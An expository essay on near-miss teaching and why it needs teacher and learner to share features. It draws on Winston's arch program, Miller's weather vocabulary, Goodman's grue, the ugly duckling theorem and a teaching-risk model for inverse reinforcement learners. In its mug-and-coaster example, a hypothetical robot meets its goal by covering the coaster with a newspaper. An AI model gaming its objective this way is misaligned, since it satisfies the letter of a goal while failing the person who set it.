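# Why near-miss teaching presupposes a shared feature vocabulary

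## What a near miss is and what it takes for granted

A near miss is an example that does not fit a concept because of a single difference. The idea comes from early research on machine learning, in which a teacher would show a program an example of a concept and then a near miss, and the program would learn from the difference between them. Patrick Winston's doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), *Learning structural descriptions from examples* (1970), presented a program that could learn what an arch is from four pictures of toy blocks. Later near-miss systems built on this program.

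The attraction of the method is speed. Most psychological theories of the time treated learning as slow adjustment over many repetitions. Minsky and Papert (1971), in *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence*, were more interested in why a child can often learn what a word means from one explanation that nobody repeats, and they took Winston's program as a model of that kind of learning. (Marvin Minsky had supervised the thesis; Seymour Papert was his colleague.)

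However, near misses speed up learning only if the learner sees the same single change in a scene that the teacher does. Otherwise, the example doesn't single out what the teacher changed.

### The arch, scene by scene

Winston's program turned each picture into a network. Some nodes stood for particular blocks, others for general notions such as "brick", and labelled arrows between nodes stood for relations. Minsky and Papert describe a lesson of four scenes.

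The first scene shows two upright bricks with a third lying across them. The teacher tells the program that this is an arch, and the program stores the network under that name. Since the arrows record only relative positions, the same network fits arches that look quite different in a picture.

In the second scene the two uprights touch. The program compares the new network with those already in its memory (tables, towers and a few others) and finds that the arch is the closest. It then builds another network to describe the difference. It pairs up the nodes of the two descriptions, using rules of thumb about which ones correspond, and attaches a note to each pair that records how they differ, if at all. The teacher says that this is not an arch. The program adds a "rejection pointer" to the contact relation, and from then on it does not classify any structure whose uprights touch as an arch.

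In the third scene, the top block no longer rests on the uprights, so the support relations are missing. The teacher again says no, and the program adds an "enforcement pointer" to mark support as required.

The fourth scene is a positive example with a wedge on top in place of the brick. The program could have created a class "brick-or-wedge", but Minsky and Papert call that extremely conservative. Winston's rule was to look in memory for the smallest existing class that contains both shapes. The candidates at this point are "prism" and "object", so the program chooses "prism". If the teacher had used a pyramid, the program would have had to use "object", the class of all bodies. After four scenes, the program defines an arch as a prism resting on two upright blocks that do not touch.

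Each of these steps relies on something the program had before the lesson began. Minsky and Papert say that it could recognise contact, support and some other relations of position "from the start". Without a contact relation, the program could not have recorded what the teacher changed between the first two scenes. The teacher's "no" would then have contradicted the earlier "yes" without showing the program why the second scene failed. The wedge example relies on the program already having the class "prism" in memory. Without that class, the program would have generalised the top block to any object and accepted a pyramid, which the teacher might have wanted to exclude.

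The program also needed help choosing among differences. Even in the standard demonstration, the teacher's single change produced more than one difference in the program's network. According to Minsky and Papert, the second scene's network differed from the first "in only a few respects", and in the third scene the program acted on the most prominent difference. The lesson worked because the program ranked the intended difference first.

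The program also did not learn the teacher's idea of an arch. An adult who sees the uprights pushed together may well say that the hole has gone, but Minsky and Papert concede that the learned description contains no explicit idea of a hole or a surrounded passage. This does no harm within the lesson, because the hole disappears exactly when the uprights touch. But if someone fills the gap with a loose block that touches neither upright, the passage is gone and the two uprights still satisfy the program's description. Freiling, in *Functions and Frames in the Learning of Structures*, proposed to improve Winston's program by having it also represent the functional properties of objects, which changes the vocabulary but not the teaching method.

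### Priorities, order and preparation

Minsky and Papert acknowledged that the method left much to its designer. Among blocks, they wrote, "support" and "contact" ought to outrank colour, particular shapes, and relations such as "in front of". Another domain might need a different ranking, and the wrong one would make learning slow or misdirected. They concluded that before a child or machine can learn this way, it must acquire, group and connect the more elementary descriptions that the lesson will use.

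They also warned that examples in the wrong order could permanently mislead the program. This is a separate problem and easier to solve. Young, Plotkin and Linz, in *Analysis of an Extended Concept-Learning Task*, replaced the single evolving description with two limits for each feature. The lower limit covers what the examples so far have shown to be acceptable, and only positive examples move it. The upper limit marks how general the concept could still be, and only negative examples move it.

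After the program has seen arches with a brick and a wedge on top, its lower limit for the top block is "prism" and its upper limit is still "object". A structure with a pyramid on top, labelled "not an arch", then lowers the upper limit to "prism", so the two limits match. The near miss is useful here because only the top block is wrong, which makes it clear which feature's limit should move. If the uprights had also been wrong, the program could not have determined which limit to move.

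Young and colleagues report that, under suitable assumptions, their procedure learns the concept correctly from enough data, and that the order of the examples does not affect the outcome. A better algorithm can therefore remove the dependence on order, but this one still starts from a given set of features, already arranged in hierarchies.

Minsky and Papert state the difficulty most directly through an example from Jean Piaget's experiments. Children of about five agree that there are as many eggs as egg-cups when the two match up, but say that there are more eggs once someone spreads the eggs out. Minsky and Papert imagine a kindly teacher who explains that *spatially* there are more eggs but *numerically* there are still as many eggs as cups. They observe that no child of five will follow this and that the lesson "begs the entire question", because the child has no sharp distinction between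 the spatial and the numerical and would not need the lesson if he could use that distinction well.

Showing the child would probably work no better than telling him. When the eggs are spread out, an adult sees only the spacing change, but a child who judges "more" by how far things extend sees the quantity change.

In their account, the child already has several concepts of quantity but lacks a way of classifying them and choosing the right one for the question, so his difficulty is more than a simple gap in vocabulary. He can reliably say which of two things is wider or taller when nobody is asking which is "more". They present this as a "mini-theory" based on an interpretation of Piaget's findings, and they did not test it with an experiment of their own. They expect the child to learn to classify and choose among these concepts over several years, largely by working out his own ways of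 describing things.

### Whose differences count

*Using Near Misses to Teach Concepts to a Human Intelligence System* (Barnwell, 2018), a master's thesis that Winston supervised, defines a near miss relative to the learner's current model, though the teacher picks the examples. Barnwell's program, STUDENT, learns concepts such as revenge from short English sentences. An example is a near miss if exactly one change to STUDENT's current model would make the model consistent with it. This is stricter than Winston's rule, which required only negative examples to be near misses and let his program learn from positive examples with any number of differences. STUDENT learns nothing from an example that is too far from its model, and reports this to the teacher.

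In one run the teacher used four examples. The first had Mary harming Sue and Sue harming Mary in return. The next two changed the people, so that the program came to accept anyone in either role. The last had Sue harming Mary *accidentally*, with the label "not revenge". The program could use this example because it already represents adverbs as separate items in a sentence.

If nearness is measured by the differences the learner itself counts, one-step learning is close to guaranteed, and the difficulty falls on the teacher, who has to know what the learner's model looks like. Barnwell describes a "covenant" under which the teacher should teach only what the student already almost knows and avoid examples with coincidental properties. A square is a bad first example of a rectangle, and the word RED in red marker is a bad example of the colour, because the student may think the letters are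 what matters. If the teacher breaks the covenant, Barnwell says, the program is likely to form a wrong model. The student also has duties, such as explaining its reasoning so that the teacher can see where it went wrong.

Knowing the learner's model is hard even for the people who built the learner. Connell and Brady (1985), in *Generating and Generalizing Models of Visual Objects*, connected a descendant of Winston's program to a vision system, so that it learned from camera images of tools and model aeroplanes instead of hand-made descriptions. The program described a tack hammer with 51 assertions and a model Boeing 747 with 239. Connell and Brady admit that, despite their experience with the system, they usually could not predict accurately what description a new image would produce. A teacher in that position can make one change to an object but has little idea how many changes the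 program will record.

Part of Connell and Brady's answer was to design the descriptions so that things which look similar receive similar descriptions. They borrowed the idea from Gray codes, which are used in digital communication to write numbers so that neighbours differ in one binary digit (one is 01, two is 11, three is 10). They extended it to measurements by covering each scale with overlapping ranges and describing a value by the set of ranges it falls into. For example, four is the set {b, f, i}, five is {c, f, i} and six is {c, g, i}. Four and five differ in one member and four and six in two, so counting mismatches gives the distance between values. The members that four and five share, {f, i}, describe the interval from four to five, so the program can generalise from two examples by deleting whatever does not match.

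The same method works for categories. A claw hammer is {claw, hammer, tool}, a tack hammer is {tack, hammer, tool} and a crescent wrench is {crescent, wrench, tool}, so the two hammers are closer to each other than either is to the wrench.

This coding makes it more likely that a small visible change will be a small change in the description, but only along scales that someone has already put in and at the resolution they chose. Connell and Brady ran into this limit with two kinds of hammer. The pein (the end of the head opposite the striking face) is more strongly curved on a claw hammer than on a rip hammer. A program that can describe a pein only as "curved" or "straight" will separate a claw hammer from a mason's hammer, but it will give the claw and rip hammers the same description. They write that if the learner cannot express a distinction, it cannot learn the concept.

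They fixed this by telling the program that one pein is much more curved than the other and by dividing the curvature scale more finely. No pair of hammers was enough to produce this change by itself. The fix was easy because the system already measured curvature as a number and had only been rounding it too coarsely.

They also had a practical reservation about near misses. Changing a single item in the description of the tack hammer produced shapes that were not hammers, but these matched no real object. It is also hard to think of a real object that is a near miss for a broad category such as "aeroplane". Their program therefore learned mostly from positive examples.

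Flann and Dietterich argued in *Selecting Appropriate Representations for Learning from Examples*, a 1986 conference paper, that Winston's program succeeded because arches are alike in structure and the program described structure, so simple features such as "touching" were enough to separate arches from the rest. They contrasted this with J. R. Quinlan's attempt to have a program learn which chess positions are lost in exactly three moves. Such positions are alike in what happens next, but they need not look alike. Quinlan spent two man-months designing and testing a vocabulary for the board, and the program still needed at least 334 examples. Flann and Dietterich's own program first translated board positions into moves and their outcomes, then generalised from those, which by their account took many fewer examples. This evidence concerns the fit between a vocabulary and a concept more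 than the fit between two agents, but it also indicates that how much one example can teach depends heavily on the terms in which the learner describes it.

### The mug and the coaster

Suppose someone wants a robot to put mugs on coasters and gives it two photographs. The first shows a mug on its coaster and is labeled "goal met". The second shows the mug beside the coaster and is labeled "goal not met". As far as the person can tell, nothing else has changed.

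A *feature* is a property or relation that an agent uses to tell scenes apart, such as the colour of the mug or whether it is on the coaster. An agent's *feature vocabulary* is the set of features it uses to describe scenes and count the differences between them. A *single-feature contrast* is a pair of scenes that differ in exactly one feature of a stated vocabulary, whatever their labels. A *near miss* is a negative example that differs from a positive one in one feature of the *teacher's* vocabulary. The two photographs are a single-feature contrast in the person's vocabulary, and the second is a near miss. Whether the robot also finds one difference depends on its own vocabulary.

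The robot's vocabulary can differ from the person's in at least three ways. The first is a *missing feature*, which the teacher uses and the learner does not register. A robot that lists the objects on the table and their colours, but not the relations between them, would give both photographs the same description and then receive opposite labels for it. The claw and rip hammers were another example.

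A *mixed feature* combines several of the teacher's features, so the learner can't isolate the one the teacher changed. The robot might have a single measure of tidiness, which goes up when a mug is on a coaster and also when things stand well away from the table's edge. Moving the mug off its coaster lowers the measure, and the robot learns to keep the measure high. In many kitchens it will behave well, but it will score a mug lower for being near the edge, even if the mug is on a coaster and the person is happy with it there. Piaget's five-year-old, who doesn't yet fully separate number from extent, seems to be in a similar position.

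Finally, an *extra feature* is one that the learner registers but the teacher doesn't, so the teacher can't deliberately hold it fixed. The camera's exposure may have shifted between the two shots. The second photograph also shows more bare cork, because the mug no longer covers the coaster, and the person may never have thought of visible cork as a separate feature. The labels fit "the mug is on the coaster", "the picture is brighter" and "no cork is showing" equally well. A robot that learns "no cork is showing" could meet its goal by laying a newspaper over the coaster. Here the robot may have the right feature and still learn the wrong lesson, which is why ranking differences mattered so much to Minsky and Papert.

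### A strong claim and a weak one

One could draw a strong or a weak conclusion from this. The strong one is that no number of contrasts can teach a distinction to a learner that does not already have the teacher's features. The weak one is that a learner needs those features beforehand to learn the intended distinction from a single contrast, though it might acquire them by a slower route.

Connell and Brady's remark about distinctions that a learner cannot express sounds like the strong form. The early programs give it only partial support, because their vocabularies were not entirely fixed. Winston's program added every concept it learned to its vocabulary. Before it learned "arch", a certain scene of nine blocks would have produced a hopelessly complex set of relations. Afterwards, the program could describe the same scene in terms of arches. "Arch" had become a feature that later lessons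 could use, but it was a compound of contact, support and shape, which the program could already recognise. The strong form could be plausible only as a claim about such ingredients and whether contrasts can ever supply a new one. People sometimes form new features, which already makes the strong form doubtful for them.

A learner that acquired a new feature from contrasts alone, without anyone naming it or building it in, would refute the strong form but not the weak form, which allows for slow acquisition. To refute the weak form, a learner would have to form the missing feature from a single pair and then judge correctly in scenes where its old features and the teacher's lead to different answers, such as a mug next to a coaster covered with a newspaper.

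## Why the number of differences depends on the vocabulary

Both forms of the claim assume that a pair of scenes can differ in one feature for the teacher and in several for the learner. This is easy to picture when the learner lacks some of the teacher's features, like the robot that records objects but not the relations between them. It can also happen when the two agents can distinguish exactly the same situations. The philosopher David Miller published the standard example in the 1970s.

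### Miller's weather

Miller was writing about truthlikeness, the idea that one false theory can be closer to the truth than another. A natural way to measure this is to count each theory's errors. Miller objected that the count changes with the choice of words, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his objection with a small model of the weather.

Describing a day by whether it is hot, rainy and windy gives eight kinds of day. We could instead describe it by whether it is hot, *Minnesotan* and *Arizonan*, where a day is Minnesotan if it is both hot and rainy or neither, and Arizonan if it is both hot and windy or neither. Anyone who has one description of a day can work out the other, so both vocabularies distinguish the same eight kinds of day.

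The table describes all eight kinds of day in both vocabularies (1 means the feature is present) and gives the number of features in which each differs from a hot, rainy, windy day.

| Kind of day | Hot, rainy, windy | Differences | Hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan | Differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot, rainy, windy | 1 1 1 | 0 | 1 1 1 | 0 |
| hot, rainy, still | 1 1 0 | 1 | 1 1 0 | 1 |
| hot, dry, windy | 1 0 1 | 1 | 1 0 1 | 1 |
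| hot, dry, still | 1 0 0 | 2 | 1 0 0 | 2 |
| cold, rainy, windy | 0 1 1 | **1** | 0 0 0 | **3** |
| cold, rainy, still | 0 1 0 | 2 | 0 0 1 | 2 |
| cold, dry, windy | 0 0 1 | 2 | 0 1 0 | 2 |
| cold, dry, still | 0 0 0 | **3** | 0 1 1 | **1** |

If the truth is "hot, rainy, windy", the forecast "cold, rainy, windy" has one error in the ordinary vocabulary and three in the other. The forecast "cold, dry, still" has three errors in the ordinary vocabulary and one in the other.

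Logic gives no reason to treat "Minnesotan" as an artificial compound and "rainy" as basic, because the definitions also work in the other direction: a day is rainy if and only if it is hot exactly when it is Minnesotan. Someone who grew up with the word "Minnesotan" could call "rainy" the artificial compound. Any reason for preferring the ordinary words has to come from outside logic.

Suppose a teacher thinks in terms of hot, rainy and windy, and a learner in terms of hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan. The teacher has shown a hot, rainy, windy day as a positive example and now wants to teach that heat matters. For the teacher, a cold, rainy, windy day labelled "no" is a near miss. For the learner, all three features have changed, so any of them could explain the label. The learner would have found a cold, dry, still day much more helpful, but a careful teacher would avoid that example because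 it changes three of the teacher's features at once.

A lesson about rain goes wrong in a way that is harder to notice. The teacher labels a hot, rainy, windy day "yes" and a hot, dry, windy day "no". The teacher and the learner each see exactly one difference, and the learner concludes that a "yes" day has to be Minnesotan, which means rainy if the day is hot and dry if it is cold. The learner then classifies all four kinds of hot day correctly, so a teacher who tested it only on hot days would think the lesson had worked. But it gets all four kinds of cold day wrong.

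### Grue and the trouble with similarity

Nelson Goodman raised a problem of the same form in the 1950s. He called a thing *grue* if it is green and examined before a certain future date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence supports "grue" as well as it supports "green". Yet people expect emeralds first examined after the date to be green. Among things that are either green or blue, "grue" is equivalent to "green if and only if examined before the date", so it has the same structure as "Minnesotan".

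A teacher's contrast does not show whether the concept being taught is "green" or "grue" (green if first examined before some future date, and blue otherwise). If the teacher holds up a green stone and a blue one today and says "yes" to the green one, an agent that thinks in terms of green and an agent that thinks in terms of grue each see one difference. They will agree about every stone until that date.

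Goodman (1972), in *Seven Strictures on Similarity*, argued that similarity cannot settle the choice between "green" and "grue", even if we say that green emeralds resemble each other while a green emerald and a blue one do not, though both may be grue. He wrote that the future will certainly be like the past, because whatever happens will be like the past in some way. Suppose that the measurements so far lie on a straight line. Wherever the next one falls, some curve will pass through it and all the others, so it will be like them in lying on that curve. Predicting the next measurement therefore requires saying which likeness counts.

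He also argued that nobody can tell whether two trials repeat the same experiment without at least a partial theory of what matters in it. This applies to near misses, because a teacher who claims to have changed one thing is also claiming to have kept everything else the same.

Goodman's examples show how quickly the relevant likenesses can shift. At an airport check-in, a bystander may group the luggage by shape, size and colour, while the pilot cares about weight and the passengers about destination and owner. In another example, two glasses hold colourless liquid and a third holds red liquid. The first two look most alike, but the first contains water, the second hydrochloric acid and the third water with a drop of vegetable dye. A thirsty person would group the first with the third.

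Measuring similarity as a distance, instead of counting shared properties, does not avoid the problem. Blumson's *Two Conceptions of Similarity* argues that these two ideas are logically independent, but somebody still has to choose the dimensions of the space in which distance is measured. Even for a single quality such as pitch, Goodman asked whether notes are more alike when their frequencies are closer, or whether middle C is more like the C an octave above it than like a note closer in frequency. He accepted that laboratory methods can produce consistent maps of such qualities, but he thought the maps create a standard of similarity more than they reveal one.

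He concluded that "similar" works like a blank to fill in. Once a speaker says which property two things share, calling them similar adds nothing. "Nearly an arch" is incomplete in the same way until someone specifies which features are being compared.

However, Goodman conceded that ordinary talk of similarity is clear enough when the context is narrow. Near-miss teaching may provide such a context, since a teacher and a learner looking at the same few blocks for the same purpose may well treat the same properties as relevant. Goodman's examples show that the relevant properties can vary between people and occasions, but not how often they vary within a lesson.

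### The ugly duckling theorem

A learner cannot avoid choosing a vocabulary by counting every possible difference. Satosi Watanabe's 1969 ugly duckling theorem, named after Hans Christian Andersen's story, implies that by that count a duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other.

The objects here are the eight kinds of day. We can treat a predicate as the set of objects it is true of, so "hot" is the set of the four hot kinds of day. Each object is either in a given set or not, so there are 2^8 = 256 sets. They include "hot", "rainy" and "Minnesotan", along with many sets that have no name in any language.

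For any two of the objects, *a* and *b*, a predicate tells them apart if it is true of one and false of the other. It can be true of *a* but not *b*, or of *b* but not *a*. In each case, it can be true or false of each of the other six objects, which gives 2^6 = 64 predicates. So 2 × 64 = 128 predicates tell *a* and *b* apart. Of the other 128, 64 are true of both and 64 of neither.

The same argument applies to any two objects, so every pair differs in exactly 128 predicates. A learner that weighted all 256 predicates equally would therefore find no near misses, because no pair has a single difference, or even fewer differences than any other pair. With *n* objects, each pair differs in 2^(n−1) predicates, which is half of the total. Goodman used the same kind of count to argue that any two things have as many properties in common as any other two.

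Such a learner could not generalise either. Suppose it sees a hot, rainy, windy day and the teacher's three contrasts, all labelled. Of the 256 sets, 16 agree with all four labels. Each of the four kinds of day it has not seen is in eight of those 16 sets and missing from the other eight, so the learner has no basis for classifying any of them.

Real learners do not treat all 256 predicates alike, and the theorem does not imply that they do. A vocabulary of three features includes three of the predicates and leaves out the other 253, which allows two days to be close to each other. A learner could instead keep all the predicates and give most of them very little weight. Either way, the learner needs some preference among predicates before the lesson starts, and the theorem does not specify which one.

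### What a shared vocabulary saves

Near misses are very efficient when the teacher and the learner share a vocabulary. With *n* yes-or-no features, an example has *n* single-feature contrasts, one for each feature that could change. There are 2^n possible scenes, but multiplying 2^n by *n* counts each contrasting pair twice, so the total number of single-feature contrasts is n × 2^(n−1). This is 5,120 for ten features and about 10.5 million for 20.

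These pairs are still a small share of all pairs. With 10 features, about one pair in 100 differs in only one feature, and with 20, about one in 52,000 does. A learner that meets scenes at random will rarely see such a pair, which is a good reason to have a teacher choose them.

How much a learner can infer from *n* contrasts depends on the concept. A *conjunctive* concept, such as "hot and windy", requires certain features to have certain values and ignores the others. Given one positive example, each feature either must keep its value or does not matter, so with ten features there are 2^10 = 1,024 possible concepts. The teacher then changes one feature at a time. A "no" means that the feature matters and a "yes" means that it does not, so each contrast halves the number of candidates, and ten contrasts leave only one.

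A teacher who already knows the concept can use fewer examples. A second positive example that changes every irrelevant feature at once shows that none of those features matters. The teacher then needs only one near miss for each relevant feature. If three out of 20 features matter, five examples are enough, including the first. Changing one feature at a time would take 21.

Both methods assume that the concept is a conjunction in the learner's vocabulary. "Rainy" is a conjunction of one feature for the teacher with ordinary words, but it is not a conjunction for the learner with Miller's words. Suppose that this teacher completes the set of contrasts. The learner has already concluded that days have to be Minnesotan. The teacher then labels a hot, rainy, still day "yes", and a cold, rainy, windy day "yes" too. In the learner's terms, the cold day has none of the three features, while the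 original example had all of them. A conjunction that accepts both days cannot require any feature to be present or absent, so it would also accept the hot, dry, windy day, which the teacher labelled "no". No conjunction in the learner's vocabulary therefore fits all four labels.

The learner can therefore detect that something is wrong, which it could not do after the first near miss. It can also recover if it considers compounds, since "hot if and only if Minnesotan" is the teacher's concept. But it then has more candidates and needs more examples to choose among them. Miller's case therefore supports the weak claim about learning in one step, but not the strong claim that contrasts can never teach the distinction.

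### How many vocabularies there are to rule out

A teacher who suspects a mismatch has to find out which features the learner uses. Miller's vocabulary belongs to a family whose members are easy to count. The *exclusive-or* of two features is true when exactly one of them is true. "Minnesotan" is the opposite of the exclusive-or of hot and rainy. A feature and its opposite always change together, so they can count as the same feature here.

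Combining three features with exclusive-or gives seven features: the original three, one for each pair, and one for all three, which is true when an odd number of the originals are present. There are 35 ways to choose three of the seven. In seven of those choices, one feature can be worked out from the other two, so the three can't separate all eight kinds of day. The remaining 28 choices are vocabularies that all make the same distinctions between days, and they include the teacher's and Miller's.

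The teacher's three contrasts change only the heat, only the rain or only the wind. All three are single-feature contrasts in just one of the 28 vocabularies, the teacher's own. A change in heat affects every learner feature that has "hot" as an ingredient, so it affects only one if "hot" appears in only one. The same goes for rain and wind. If all three contrasts are single-feature, each of the learner's three features has one ingredient and is therefore one of the teacher's. In nine of the other vocabularies, including Miller's, two of the contrasts are still single-feature. In 15 only one is, and in three none are.

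The number of possible vocabularies grows quickly, from 83,328 for five features to about 10^23 for ten. Mathematical models of mismatched teachers and learners use the same kind of mixing, but with weighted sums instead of exclusive-or.

The teacher's task is easier than these totals suggest. If the learner can report which of its features changed in each contrast, three contrasts are enough to identify its vocabulary among the 28, and ten are enough among the 10^23. Each contrast shows which of the learner's features contain the ingredient that the teacher changed. A report of only *how many* features changed would leave at most three of the 28. The main difficulty is getting such a report. Barnwell's student program had to explain its reasoning for much the same reason. A teacher who sees only the learner's verdicts on new examples has less information.

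If the learner's features need not be exclusive-or compounds, the learner can agree with the teacher about single-feature contrasts from one example and disagree about them from another. Any three yes-or-no features that separate the eight kinds of day make a usable vocabulary. There are 8! = 40,320 ways to assign the eight codes in the table to the eight kinds of day. Each vocabulary appears 48 times in that count, because its features can be reordered and either value of each can be called "yes", so there are 840 different vocabularies. In 24 of them, the teacher's three contrasts with a hot, rainy, windy day are all single-feature contrasts. Only one of the 24 matches the teacher's single-feature contrasts from every other kind of day, so a learner using any of the other 23 will disagree with the teacher about some contrasts from other examples.

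These counts assume that the learner separates the same eight situations. A missing feature would merge some of them, and extra features would split them in ways the teacher could not list.

### Natural properties and inborn preferences

An obvious objection to this argument is that "Minnesotan" and "grue" are silly words that no creature thinks in. Several philosophers have tried to explain why, and their explanations are the main replies to the argument.

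One reply to Miller is that some properties are real divisions in nature and others are not. Philosophers say that the real ones carve reality at its joints, an image that goes back to Plato. On this view, "hot, rainy, windy" gives the right count of errors because those words name real properties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises an objection that matters for learners too. Suppose we know only that today is rainy. In the ordinary vocabulary, this makes "cold, rainy, windy" a better guess than "cold, dry, windy", whatever else turns out to be true. In Miller's vocabulary it does not, because if the day is hot, rainy and windy, the first guess contains three errors and the second contains two. So we can't use the evidence to tell which guess is closer until we know which vocabulary is right. The encyclopedia suggests that there might be evidence for this as well, for example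 if only real properties enter into causal relations.

Another reply, from Pavel Tichý, denies that the two vocabularies describe the same possibilities. On his view a possibility is partly defined by its neighbours. "Hot, rainy, windy" has "cold, rainy, windy" next to it, but "hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan" does not have "cold, not Minnesotan, not Arizonan" next to it, so the two pairs of sentences cannot mean the same things. Raclavský's *Conceptual Dependence of Verisimilitude* similarly rejects Miller's demand that closeness to the truth should survive translation. This may rescue the theory of truthlikeness, but it does not help the teacher, because if Tichý is right, the teacher and the learner have different sets of possibilities in mind even when they are looking at the same sky.

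*New Work for a Theory of Universals* (Lewis 1983) gives the most detailed account of real divisions. Lewis argued that if any class of things counts as a property, then any two things share infinitely many properties and differ in infinitely many others, even if they are perfect duplicates, so shared properties can't account for resemblance. He therefore distinguished a small group of *natural* properties, which account for resemblance and causal powers. Naturalness comes in degrees, and green is more natural than grue. The ugly duckling theorem then doesn't apply, because it holds only if all predicates count equally.

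Lewis also used natural properties to explain how a thought can be about one thing rather than another. Someone doing sums means addition, not "quaddition", an operation Saul Kripke invented that gives the same results as addition for small numbers but gives 5 whenever a number is above some limit. The person's mental states might fit either interpretation equally well. Lewis held that addition is the correct interpretation because it is more natural, since the rule for quaddition contains an extra "or".

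This principle is for choosing between interpretations that fit the learner's behaviour equally well, including what the learner would do in other circumstances. It does not guarantee that the learner has picked up the teacher's concept. If Miller's learner says "no" on cold rainy days, the interpretation "rainy" is ruled out, however natural it is. Lewis also allowed that a person could intend to quadd, though he thought it would take a special effort.

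Quine (1969) attributed the preference to the learner. People expect the next emerald to be green, he argued, because two green emeralds are more similar than two grue ones would be if only one of them were green. He admitted that the scientific standing of this notion of similarity was doubtful, but he thought learners could not do without it. In a passage quoted in the encyclopedia article *Natural kind*, he observes that an animal rewarded for responding to a red circle will respond to a pink ellipse more readily than to a blue triangle. Without some such spacing of qualities before learning starts, he says, all stimuli would be equally alike and equally different, and nobody could form a habit. This argument is close to the ugly duckling theorem, but Quine also concludes that learners must start with a bias, because they do learn.

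I think Quine's reply is the strongest objection to a pessimistic reading of the counts. The figures of 28 and 10^23 count the vocabularies that logic allows, without measuring how likely any of them is. If real learners never recode hot and rainy as "Minnesotan", then most of these vocabularies pose little problem for a teacher. There is also a practical difference that logic doesn't capture, since a rain gauge detects rain directly, whereas a device for detecting Minnesotan days would also need a thermometer.

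Someone who builds a learner can also choose its features. In *Notes on Quine's Natural Kinds*, John McCarthy (JMC 1987), one of the founders of AI, describes the problem of natural kinds as one that successful AI has to evade rather than solve. Winston's program evaded it in the sense that it started with the features of contact and support built in.

All of these replies, if they succeed, show that some vocabularies are privileged, by nature or by the way learners are made. Near-miss teaching requires, more specifically, that the teacher and the learner privilege the same one. This is plausible for two people. In a passage reproduced in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012), Quine says that the human sense of similarity is presumably a product of natural selection, insofar as it fits the regularities of nature. People who share that evolutionary history should share much of that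 sense. But Quine adds that a person's standards of similarity change and multiply with age, and that science moves away from the inborn ones. Children could therefore privilege a different vocabulary from adults, as Piaget's five-year-olds seem to.

The features that stand out to people also need not be the ones that matter most in nature. Nathan (2009), in *Simple Colours*, begins from Quine's remark that colour is "king in our innate quality space, but undistinguished in cosmic circles". People sort things by colour without effort, though colour has no special place in physics. A robot with a depth sensor and no colour camera would have its own quality space, without colour. Researchers have to measure how closely a trained network's quality space matches a person's.

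Even if both agents use only natural properties, the robot may still learn a different lesson from the one the person intended. The unintended lessons in the two mug photographs, such as "no cork is showing", contain no hidden date or extra "or", so excluding gerrymandered properties would not rule them out. A robot biased towards visible cork could learn its rule from one pair of photographs, as quickly as another robot learns the rule the person had in mind.

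## Mathematical models of a teacher and a learner with different features

If features are numbers, a matrix can describe how a learner's features relate to a teacher's, and we can calculate how much a mismatch could reduce the learner's performance. Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, did this for a learner that watches a teacher act and tries to do equally well. In one of their examples, a self-driving car that has only cameras and distance sensors learns from a human driver, who thinks about the road in high-level terms.

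### A learner that sees through a matrix

In Haug and colleagues' model, the teacher describes each situation *s* by a list of numbers, φ(*s*), one for each feature. The model represents the goal as a *reward function*, a rule that scores outcomes. The reward is a weighted sum of the teacher's features, *w* · φ(*s*), which means that each feature is multiplied by its weight and the results are added. Haug and colleagues scale the weight vector *w* to have length 1.

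The learner receives *A*φ(*s*) instead of the teacher's feature vector φ(*s*). The matrix *A* has one row for each of the learner's features and one column for each of the teacher's. A row with a single non-zero entry copies one of the teacher's features, perhaps on a different scale, while a row with several non-zero entries combines several of them. If a column is all zeros, the learner does not register the corresponding teacher feature.

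We can summarize a *policy*, or way of behaving, by adding up each feature over time, counting later moments for less. If μ is the list of totals, the policy earns a reward of *w* · μ. A learner that shares the teacher's features can therefore earn as much as the teacher by matching the teacher's totals, even without learning the weights *w*. A learner with different features can only match *A*μ, and two policies with the same *A*μ may earn very different rewards.

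Haug and colleagues show that a perfect demonstration can teach a learner the opposite of what the teacher wants. Their example is a row of five cells, whose rewards from left to right are −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 before scaling. The agent starts in a random cell and has to move one cell left or right at every step. The best policy is to go to the right-hand end and then move back and forth between the last two cells, which earns 0.75 per step on average. The mirror-image policy does the same at the left-hand end and earns −0.75 per step, the worst possible result. A learner that can detect only whether it is in the central cell cannot distinguish the two policies, because both pass through the centre equally often and equally early.

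The teacher can reduce the danger by demonstrating a policy that earns less. If she goes to the centre and then alternates between it and the cell on its right, she earns only 0.25 per step. The only other deterministic policy that looks the same to the learner alternates between the centre and the cell on its left, which earns −0.25, still much better than −0.75.

### Teaching risk

The *kernel* of *A* is the set of changes in the teacher's features that leave the learner's description unchanged. Haug and colleagues define *teaching risk* as the length of the projection of *w* onto the kernel, which is roughly how much of the reward depends on what the learner cannot see. It is 0 if none of the reward does and 1 if all of it does. In the five-cell example, the central cell has a weight of zero, so the whole reward depends on what is hidden from the learner and the risk is 1.

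Their main theorem uses this number to limit how much worse than the teacher the learner can do:

difference in true reward < ε/σ + ρ*D*

Here ε is an upper limit on the difference between the learner's and the teacher's totals, measured in the learner's features. The teaching risk is ρ, and *D* is the largest distance between the totals of any two policies. The factor σ is the smallest by which *A* scales a change perpendicular to the kernel, and so visible to the learner.

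The first term is the loss from imprecise imitation, and the second is the loss from features the learner cannot see. The first term can be large even when the teaching risk is 0. Suppose that *A* copies every feature but multiplies one of them by 0.01. Nothing is hidden, so the risk is 0, but σ is 0.01, and an imitation error of 0.01 could mean a loss of up to 1. If *A* multiplied the same feature by 0, and only that feature mattered, the risk would be 1. Teaching risk therefore distinguishes sharply between faint and missing features, although in practice a learner may have trouble with both.

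A positive risk also makes the teacher's behaviour hard to interpret. Under a technical assumption about the set of possible totals, Haug and colleagues prove that a positive risk means the best policy is not optimal for any reward function the learner can express. So whichever of these reward functions the learner attributes to a perfect teacher, it will conclude that she could have done better. But if the risk is small, the teacher's policy is nearly optimal for some reward function the learner can express.

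Their remedy is to teach features before behaviour. Teaching a feature adds a row to *A*. This might mean pointing out a quantity that a human learner had ignored, or installing a sensor in a car. A teacher who could add any row would add *w*, which amounts to telling the learner the reward function, so Haug and colleagues assume a fixed list of teachable features. Their algorithm, TRGREEDY, repeatedly picks the feature that lowers the risk most and then lets the learner train on demonstrations.

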